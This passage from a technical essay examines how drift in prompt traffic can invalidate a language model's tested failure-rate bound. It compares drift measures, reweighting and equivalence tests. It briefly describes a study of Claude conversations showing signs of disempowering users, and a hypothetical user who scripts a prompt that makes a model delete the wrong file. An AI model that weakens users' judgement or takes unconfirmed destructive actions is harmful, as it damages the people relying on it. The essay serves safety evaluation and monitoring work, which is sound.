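|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Different user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Different region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate was 73%, where a loss means that GPT-4o preferred the oracle's answer to the model's. Seegmiller and Preum conclude that even moderate drift goes with large drops in performance. But a loss isn't necessarily a failure, because both answers can be good. A model can also lose without having become any worse than it was on its original prompts, because the oracle had the advantage of training on newer ones. To measure deterioration, they would have had to grade the same model on old and new prompts against a fixed standard.

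The loss on prompts from later periods is also smaller than it looks. The 44% loss rate is less than four percentage points above the roughly 41% that two equally good models would each have with the same number of ties.

Among changes of the same kind, drift scores gave some indication of losses. As the gap between training and later prompts grew, MAUVE fell and losses tended to rise. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained on the first four of twelve periods lost 53% of comparisons and won 30% on prompts from four periods later. Among regions, California and Tokyo had relatively similar prompts, with a MAUVE score of 0.54. A model trained on prompts from Tokyo lost 77% of comparisons on prompts from California, compared with an average of 88% across regions. Seegmiller and Preum describe these patterns as correlations but give no coefficient in the text, so it isn't clear how accurately a developer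 could predict losses from drift.

The relationship between drift and loss rate doesn't hold across different kinds of change. Prompts drifted least between user groups, yet the loss rate there was almost the same as for regions and about twice the rate for later periods. A developer who knew only that MAUVE was between 0.5 and 0.65 couldn't tell whether to expect a loss rate of 44% or 87%.

Part of this gap probably comes from the design. For later periods, the oracle trained on prompts from every period up to the current one, so its training data overlapped heavily in time with the comparison model's. For the last of the twelve periods, only about a twelfth of the oracle's training prompts were current. For user groups and regions, the two models trained on prompts from entirely separate sources. The oracle may also have trained on near-copies of the test prompts, since heavy users often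 sent the same template with small changes. These differences make the three loss rates hard to compare and could exaggerate the harm from drift between user groups.

### Drift scores in other settings

*Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) relates a drift score to errors more directly. Models answered questions about edited passages, grouped by how similar each passage was to the original. Their accuracy fell as similarity decreased. Human readers' accuracy didn't consistently fall, so the edits hadn't simply made the questions unanswerable.

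The effect was weaker on tasks that required deeper reasoning, so even here the same drift score corresponded to different drops in accuracy on different tasks. Wrong answers to reading questions are much more common than failures whose rate is bounded at 3 in 100,000, so a gradual decline in average accuracy doesn't show how the rarest failures behave.

Outside language models, *DriftGuard* (2026) found that a shift of 10–15% raised the error of supply-chain forecasts from 4.8% to 12.6%, and a shift of more than 30% raised it to 21.7%. But this system deals with concept drift, where the right forecast for the same inputs changes. If last year's data imply 100 orders and customers now place 150, the model will be wrong until somebody retrains it. When only the mix of prompts changes, the right response to each prompt usually stays the same, so a large shift need not raise the failure rate.

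At the other extreme, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that shifting an input that is pure random noise changes the data but is not expected to hurt performance. Something similar might happen to a language model if a popular app began adding the date to every prompt. Embedding distances between old and new prompts could rise sharply while the model failed as often as before.

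Research on monitoring offers little help in telling these cases apart. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found that only two of its sources monitored concept drift, while changes in inputs and predictions received much more attention. It concludes that existing methods are better at finding visible changes than at showing whether those changes do harm.

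### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

Recalculating the failure rate for the new mix of prompts avoids relying on the size of the drift, but it assumes that prompts which look the same still fail at the same rate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how this assumption can be wrong, using a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription.

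They simulated two changes that both lower recorded activity. In the first, less active customers became more common. In the second, a database fault recorded zero activity for a random half of customers. They then used importance weighting to make old, labelled data match the new data, and from this estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that counts both missed cancellations and false predictions of cancellation.

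When customers really had changed, the estimate was off by only 0.01. After the database fault, it was off by 0.16, more than the 0.09 error from assuming nothing had changed. Reweighting treated the affected customers as inactive and likely to cancel, but many were still listening to music every day.

A language model could have the same problem if a faulty connector began sending requests without their attached documents. These prompts might look like short questions from the original test, on which the model rarely failed. If the model tended to invent the missing contents, the reweighted estimate would be too low. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend recording changes in the data pipeline separately from changes in users.

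Failure rates within topics can also change without a technical fault. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's model Claude that users had given feedback on. It used a classifier to find signs that a conversation could disempower the user, for instance by weakening their judgement. These signs became more common over the period and rose sharply around June 2025, but still appeared in fewer than 10% of conversations.

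A developer tracking topic shares would have noticed that the six riskiest topics all grew as a share of the total. But the rates within these topics also rose, so the change in mix explains only part of the increase. One explanation in the study is that people became more comfortable showing vulnerability or asking for advice as they got used to Claude. That would be prompt drift within a topic, which tracking topic shares can't detect. New versions of the model could also have contributed, and people who leave feedback may not be typical users. The classifier measured the potential for harm in a conversation rather than failures by the model.

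If something similar happened in the tool-use example, the original topic results would understate the new failure rate. With tool use at 5% of traffic, reweighting the true rates from launch gives 5.1 failures in 100,000. If the failure rate within tool use also doubled, to 2 in 1,000, the actual overall rate would be 10.1 in 100,000. The recalculated bound of 15 in 100,000 would still hold, but only because 1,000 tool-use tests without a failure leave enough uncertainty to keep the bound that high. If the failure rate within tool use tripled, the overall rate would be 15.1 in 100,000, which exceeds the bound.

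## How much drift should void a bound?

In OpenAI's replay study, changed conversations altered failure rates by a factor of at most about 2.5 over a few months. That result comes from one service, and a developer who relies on a bound may want a guarantee instead. If the old bound was true and traffic has drifted by a measured amount, the highest possible failure rate now depends heavily on how the developer measures drift. With most common measures, it is far above the old bound.

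### The worst case for a measured amount of drift

Let b be the old bound, here 3 in 100,000, or 0.003%. The new failure rate is highest when the only prompts that become more common are those the model fails on. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) studies how much data it takes to train a classifier that still works after its inputs change, and includes a short proof that makes the worst case easy to calculate.

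For most drift measures, we can find the worst-case failure rate by considering only two groups of prompts, failing and passing. If we replace each prompt's density ratio between new and old traffic with its group's average, the new failure rate stays the same, because it depends only on the average ratio among the failing prompts. The measured drift can't increase, because these measures average a convex function of the density ratio, and replacing values with their mean never raises such an average. The worst case is therefore the highest share q of new traffic that the failing group can reach without exceeding the measured drift.

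Four measures give four different limits:

- Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in topic shares. No group's share can change by more than this, so q = b + total variation.
- KL divergence, which also sets the detection delay of CUSUM, allows any q for which q ln(q/b) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − b)) is at most the measured value. The developer has to solve this numerically.
- Chi-square divergence is the sum of (s′ − s)²/s over all topics. Here q = b + √(chi-square × b(1 − b)).
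- If no kind of prompt has a density ratio above R, then q = R × b.

The table applies these limits to our example, in which tool use grows from 1% to 5% of traffic. The last column shows the largest drift at which the failure rate is still guaranteed to be at most 5 in 100,000.

| Measure | Value for the tool-use shift | Highest failure rate it allows | Value that guarantees 5 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
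| Total variation | 0.04 | 4% | 0.00002 |
| KL divergence | 0.041 | 0.9% | 0.0000055 |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.16 | 0.22% | 0.000013 |
| Largest density ratio | 5 | 0.015% | 1.67 |

The actual new rate is 5.1 in 100,000, or about 0.005%. All four limits hold, but the total variation limit is nearly 800 times the actual rate, while the density ratio limit is only three times the actual rate.

### Why low average drift is not enough

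Total variation, KL divergence and chi-square divergence all add up changes over all traffic, so a huge change in a tiny group of prompts barely affects them. In the worst case for KL divergence, failing prompts become about 290 times as common while the share of all other prompts falls by less than 1%. Ordinary users are unlikely to change their habits so precisely. Failures may therefore usually change little when KL divergence is low, but a low KL divergence can't guarantee this.

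A better original test helps little if drift is measured by total variation or KL divergence. Suppose the developer ran a billion tests without a failure and had a bound of 3 in a billion. After the same shift, total variation would still allow a failure rate of 4%. KL divergence would allow 0.32%, about a third of the previous figure, even though the bound is 10,000 times lower. Aigner-Horev and colleagues explain that the worst case under KL divergence shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(1/b) as b approaches zero. Chi-square divergence would allow 2.2 in 100,000, and the density ratio 15 in a billion.

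To guarantee a failure rate of 5 in 100,000 after the shift, the developer would have needed 300,000 clean tests before launch with a density ratio of at most 5, about 190 million with a chi-square divergence of 0.16, and a number with more than 360 digits with a KL divergence of 0.041. With a total variation of 0.04, no number of tests would be enough. Aigner-Horev and colleagues find a similar pattern for training data. Without drift, and if a perfect classifier exists, the amount of data needed to reach an error rate of ε grows as 1/ε. Under chi-square drift, it grows as 1/ε². They leave the KL case open and suspect that the amount may grow faster than any power of 1/ε.

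#### PSI is KL divergence in both directions

PSI has the same weakness. Each topic's contribution splits into two parts:

(s′ − s) ln(s′/s) = s′ ln(s′/s) + s ln(s/s′)

Summing the left-hand parts over all topics gives the KL divergence of current traffic from the test sample, and summing the right-hand parts gives the KL divergence of the test sample from current traffic. For the tool-use shift these are 0.041 and 0.025, which add up to the PSI of 0.066 calculated earlier.

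At a PSI of 0.1, the failure rate can rise from 0.003% to about 1.6%, more than 500 times the bound. At a PSI of 0.25, it can reach 3.5%. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, describes a PSI below 0.1 as a "very slight change". That may be accurate for the population as a whole, but it doesn't rule out a large increase in rare failures.

Guaranteeing a failure rate of 5 in 100,000 would require PSI to stay below 0.00001. The developer could not confirm that with 100,000 test prompts and a million current ones, because chance alone produces an average PSI of 0.000011 with two topics and 0.0002 with twenty.

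Du Pisanie and colleagues propose another measure for banks, the overlap between two distributions, because it is easy to explain to people without statistical training. The analyst takes the smaller of the old and new shares for each category and adds them up, which gives 1 minus the total variation. In our example the overlap is 96%, which is less reassuring than it sounds because it allows a failure rate as high as 4%.

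### Limits on density ratios

Work on rare events supports the focus on density ratios. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) study how much the probability of a rare event can change when the underlying model is slightly wrong. They reject the standard variance-based approach because the relative change it allows grows as 1/√b, which makes the approach useless for very rare events. The chi-square limit has the same problem, allowing a 74-fold rise from 3 in 100,000 and a 7,300-fold rise from 3 in a billion.

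Their alternative uses Rényi divergences, a family of measures with an adjustable order α, and builds on a formula that Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, derived. Let w be the density ratio of a prompt. For any α above 1,

new rate ≤ b^(1 − 1/α) × (average of w^α over the test distribution)^(1/α)

A higher α gives more weight to the prompts with the largest ratios. Every value of α gives a valid limit, so the developer can use the lowest limit.

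| Order α | Highest failure rate after the tool-use shift |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59% |
| 4 | 0.066% |
| 10 | 0.027% |
| No upper limit | 0.015% |

As α grows without limit, the formula becomes the largest density ratio times the old bound. In our example, this gives the same result as the optimised version, though Dupuis and colleagues call it much cruder. At test time, at most 3 in 100,000 prompts were failures and 1,000 in 100,000 were tool use, so all the failures could have been in tool use and grown fivefold.

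The cruder version overstates the risk when the fastest-growing topic is rarer than the failures. Suppose a topic grows from 1 in a million prompts to 1 in 10,000, while the other shares hardly change. The largest density ratio is 100, so the cruder version gives 300 in 100,000. But even if the model fails on every prompt in that topic, the topic adds only 10 failures per 100,000 prompts, and the other topics add at most about 3 more. A developer who knows the topic shares can always calculate the worst case by assigning the possible failures to the topics with the largest density ratios first.

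Dupuis and colleagues also show that their limit is informative (below 100%) only if the KL divergence is less than ln(1/b), which is 10.4 for our bound. The tool-use shift, at 0.041, easily meets this condition. But the condition is too weak to help set a threshold, because drift 250 times as large would also meet it.

### Topics and embeddings understate drift

The proof by Aigner-Horev and colleagues also implies that a developer who sorts prompts into topics may underestimate the drift between the full prompts. Sorting replaces density ratios with their average, which never raises the measured drift and usually lowers it.

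In the earlier case, tool-use prompts are requests to either read or delete files, and deletion requests grow from 5% to half of these prompts. As a share of all traffic, they grow from 0.05% to 2.5%.

| Measure | Tool use as one topic | Reading and deletion as separate topics |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KL divergence | 0.041 | 0.083 |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.16 | 1.2 |
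| Largest density ratio | 5 | 50 |

The largest density ratio rises most, which raises the worst-case failure rate from 0.015% to 0.15%. Splitting deletions by file type might reveal an even larger ratio.

The best possible classifier for telling old prompts from new ones has an accuracy of 50% plus half the total variation distance between them. A classifier that works from embeddings can fall short of this accuracy, and so underestimate the drift, because it misses any difference the embeddings don't preserve.

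The developer also can't measure density ratios on full prompts, because almost every prompt is unique. Even if the developer groups prompts into kinds, a kind with no examples in a test sample of 100,000 could have made up to 3 in 100,000 prompts in traffic when the sample was taken, so the developer can't tell how many times more common it has become.

To use density ratios, the developer has to assume that the failure rate within each topic has stayed the same. The overall failure rate can then change only if the topic shares change, so a limit on their density ratios also limits the failure rate. Without that assumption, none of the measures in the table can guarantee a limit on the failure rate, however small the drift between topics looks.

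### Three rules for voiding a bound

Suppose the developer can accept a failure rate of up to 5 in 100,000. It could void the old bound after any statistically significant change in prompts, after drift beyond a margin it fixed before release, or when the bound, recalculated for the new mix of prompts, exceeds 5 in 100,000.

#### Any significant change

With large samples, this rule voids a bound over changes as trivial as the rise in cooking questions from 5.0% to 5.2%. Du Pisanie and colleagues think this is why banks rarely use such tests.

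The rule also rewards developers for collecting less data. If a developer compares only 100 prompts from each period, a standard test will detect the growth in tool use from 1% to 5% about one time in five. The rest of the time, the developer keeps the old bound because the sample was too small to reveal the change.

#### A margin fixed in advance

A margin lets the developer ignore small changes. Fixing it before release matters because afterwards the developer will know which margin would let them keep the bound. For the test based on the largest relative change in any category, du Pisanie and colleagues describe a margin that shrinks as the bank's possible loss grows. They suggest using two margins, so that a change above the smaller one leads to an investigation and a change above the larger one leads to a new scorecard. The analyst can also leave out categories in which the bank would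 refuse credit anyway, and a developer could leave out topics that a filter always blocks before they reach the model.

The developer has to choose the right measure as well as the right margin. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose an average of standardised changes, weighted by the old shares, and suggest that a value above 0.1 is practically significant. With two topics, the tool-use shift scores 0.40. If the developer divides the other prompts into 19 equal topics, the same shift scores 0.013, which is below the threshold.

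A limit on the density ratio avoids this problem and follows from the acceptable rate. The old bound is 3 in 100,000 and the acceptable rate is 5 in 100,000, so no topic's share may grow by more than two thirds. For tool use, the limit is 1.67% of traffic.

#### A recalculated bound

For a test sample drawn in proportion to traffic, recalculating the bound gives almost the same decisions as limiting the density ratio, because both multiply the old bound by the growth factor of the fastest-growing topic. Recalculating is better when some topics have extra tests. With Bishop and Povyakalo's division of tests, tool use could grow to 5% without raising the bound, whereas a fixed limit of two thirds on growth would void it unnecessarily.

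Haensel and colleagues use a rule of this kind for self-driving cars, but their formula adds new usage counts to all the old ones. If tool use stayed at 1% for a year and then jumped to 5%, the cumulative share would take 73 days to reach 1.67%. The developer should calculate current shares from a recent window instead.

#### The rules applied

The table compares the rules on five changes in traffic. PSI, with its usual threshold of 0.1, represents the rules that set a margin on average drift. The significance test compares 100,000 test prompts with a million current ones.

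| Change in traffic | Actual failures per 100,000 | Any significant change | PSI above 0.1 | Any topic up by over two thirds | Recalculated bound above 5 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking grows from 5.0% to 5.2% | 1.1 | Void | Keep | Keep | Keep (3.1) |
| Tool use grows from 1% to 1.5% | 1.6 | Void | Keep | Keep | Keep (4.5) |
| Tool use grows from 1% to 5% | 5.1 | Void | Keep | Void | Void (15) |
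| Poetry grows from 1% to 5% | 1.1 | Void | Keep | Void | Void (15) |
| A new use reaches 0.1% | Unknown | Void | Keep, if a small share replaces the zero | Void | Void (103) |

The significance test voids the bound in every case, and PSI never does. Recalculating the bound leads to the right decision for the two small changes and for the harmful growth in tool use. It also voids the original bound when poetry prompts become more common, although failures haven't increased.

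The two methods also lead to different amounts of retesting. If a significance test voids the bound, the developer knows only that the distributions differ and may repeat all 100,000 tests. Recalculating the bound shows that 2,000 more tests on the growing topic, with no failures, would bring it back to 5 in 100,000. The model would almost certainly pass them all if that topic is poetry, but would probably fail at least one if it is tool use, and the developer needs to know about such failures.

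These margins leave no room for drift if the acceptable rate equals the original bound. A developer that tests 100,000 prompts to show that its failure rate is at most 3 in 100,000, and can accept no higher rate, will have to void its bound as soon as any topic grows. To allow tool use to grow fivefold, it would need a bound of 1 in 100,000 at launch, which takes 300,000 tests without a failure in a proportional sample. The model in our example has about a 4% chance of passing such a test, because its actual failure rate is 1.1 in 100,000.

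### Requiring evidence that drift is small

Setting a margin doesn't settle whether a bound should stand when the data are inconclusive. Potgieter and colleagues' test for banks raises an alarm only when the data show that some share has moved beyond the tolerance. If the data are inconclusive, the bank carries on. An equivalence test instead takes as its null hypothesis that drift has exceeded the margin, and the developer keeps the bound only if the data reject that hypothesis. Drug regulators use tests of this kind to decide whether a generic medicine behaves enough like the original.

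The null hypothesis is that tool use now makes up at least 1.67% of prompts. Suppose the developer labels 5,000 recent prompts. If the share were exactly 1.67%, the sample would contain about 83 tool-use prompts, with a 5% chance of 68 or fewer. The developer therefore keeps the bound if it counts at most 68. If tool use is still at 1%, the expected count is 50, and the developer keeps the bound about 99% of the time. If tool use has risen to 5%, the expected count is 250, and the developer will almost certainly void the bound.

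A small sample now makes it harder for the developer to pass. With 100 prompts, even finding no tool use wouldn't reject the null hypothesis, since a true share of 1.67% would produce that result 19% of the time. The developer needs about 180 prompts to have any chance of passing, and more for rarer topics. To show that a topic with 0.05% of the test sample has grown by less than two thirds, it needs about 3,600 prompts with none from that topic, or a larger sample with only a few.

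The developer keeps the bound only if every topic passes its test. The chance of keeping a bad bound is at most 5% however many topics there are, because a topic that has grown too much has at most a 5% chance of passing. But each extra topic makes it more likely that the developer will lose a good bound through bad luck, so a long list of topics calls for larger samples. For daily checks, the developer needs a confidence sequence for each topic's share, because a repeated test would eventually pass by chance even if tool use stayed just above the margin.

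An equivalence test is a good way to decide whether to keep relying on a bound, because doing so makes a claim about current traffic and the developer should have evidence for it. It would be a poor choice for a continuous alarm, because the alarm would go off whenever there was too little data. The developer can use CUSUM to detect sudden changes and run an equivalence test at each scheduled review.

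### Who decides the amount

A regulator or an industry code could set one margin for everyone. In the EU, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a chapter on safety and security. Yoshua Bengio and other independent experts led the drafting. Their statement on Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act.

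If a code or a developer's own safety framework requires a new assessment after a material change in use, someone still has to define how much change is material. For a failure-rate bound, that definition needs an acceptable failure rate, a list of topics and a policy for untested uses. Otherwise, a developer could adopt the banks' PSI threshold of 0.1 and truthfully report no material change, even though tool use had pushed the failure rate above the acceptable level.

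### Untested uses and people who search for failures

Worst-case bounds based on KL divergence, chi-square divergence and density ratios assume that current traffic contains only kinds of prompts that could have come from the test distribution. Aigner-Horev and colleagues state this as a condition. If a company connects the model to a new tool, the density ratio for prompts that use that tool is infinite, and no finite margin applies.

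The developer can at least put an upper limit on how common such prompts are. If it labels 150,000 recent prompts and finds none outside the tested topics, the rule of three limits the share of new uses to 2 in 100,000. Even if the model failed on all of them, the bound on the failure rate would rise only from 3 to 5 in 100,000. This works only if the labelling model correctly identifies new uses, and the combined confidence is 90% because either limit could be wrong.

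People who search for failures are harder to deal with because they cause exactly the kind of drift the worst case describes. Suppose one user finds a tool-use prompt that always makes the model delete the wrong file, and uses a script to send it 1,000 times in a day. On a service with a million prompts a day, failures rise from about 11 to 1,011, or 101 in 100,000. But tool use rises only from 1.0% to 1.1% of traffic. PSI is about 0.0001, the density ratio is 1.1 and the recalculated bound is 3.3 in 100,000, so none of the margins in the table would void the bound.

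Lower thresholds wouldn't fix this, since tool use varies by that much for innocent reasons. A bound from ordinary traffic describes ordinary use, so the developer needs separate tests in which people deliberately try to make the model fail. The developer can also count how many different users experience failures, so that one person's script doesn't dominate the rate.

Some limits on the failure rate hold no matter what users send. Ray and Thakkar combine sampling with software that proves parts of a program safe. In one of their examples, a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up about 0.6% of the assumed distribution. If those inputs became more common, the failure rate still couldn't exceed their new share. Developers can't prove much about a language model's responses, but they can control its permissions. If the surrounding software lets the model delete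 files without confirmation on at most 5 in 100,000 prompts, the rate of unconfirmed deletions can't exceed 5 in 100,000, even if every user tries to cause them.
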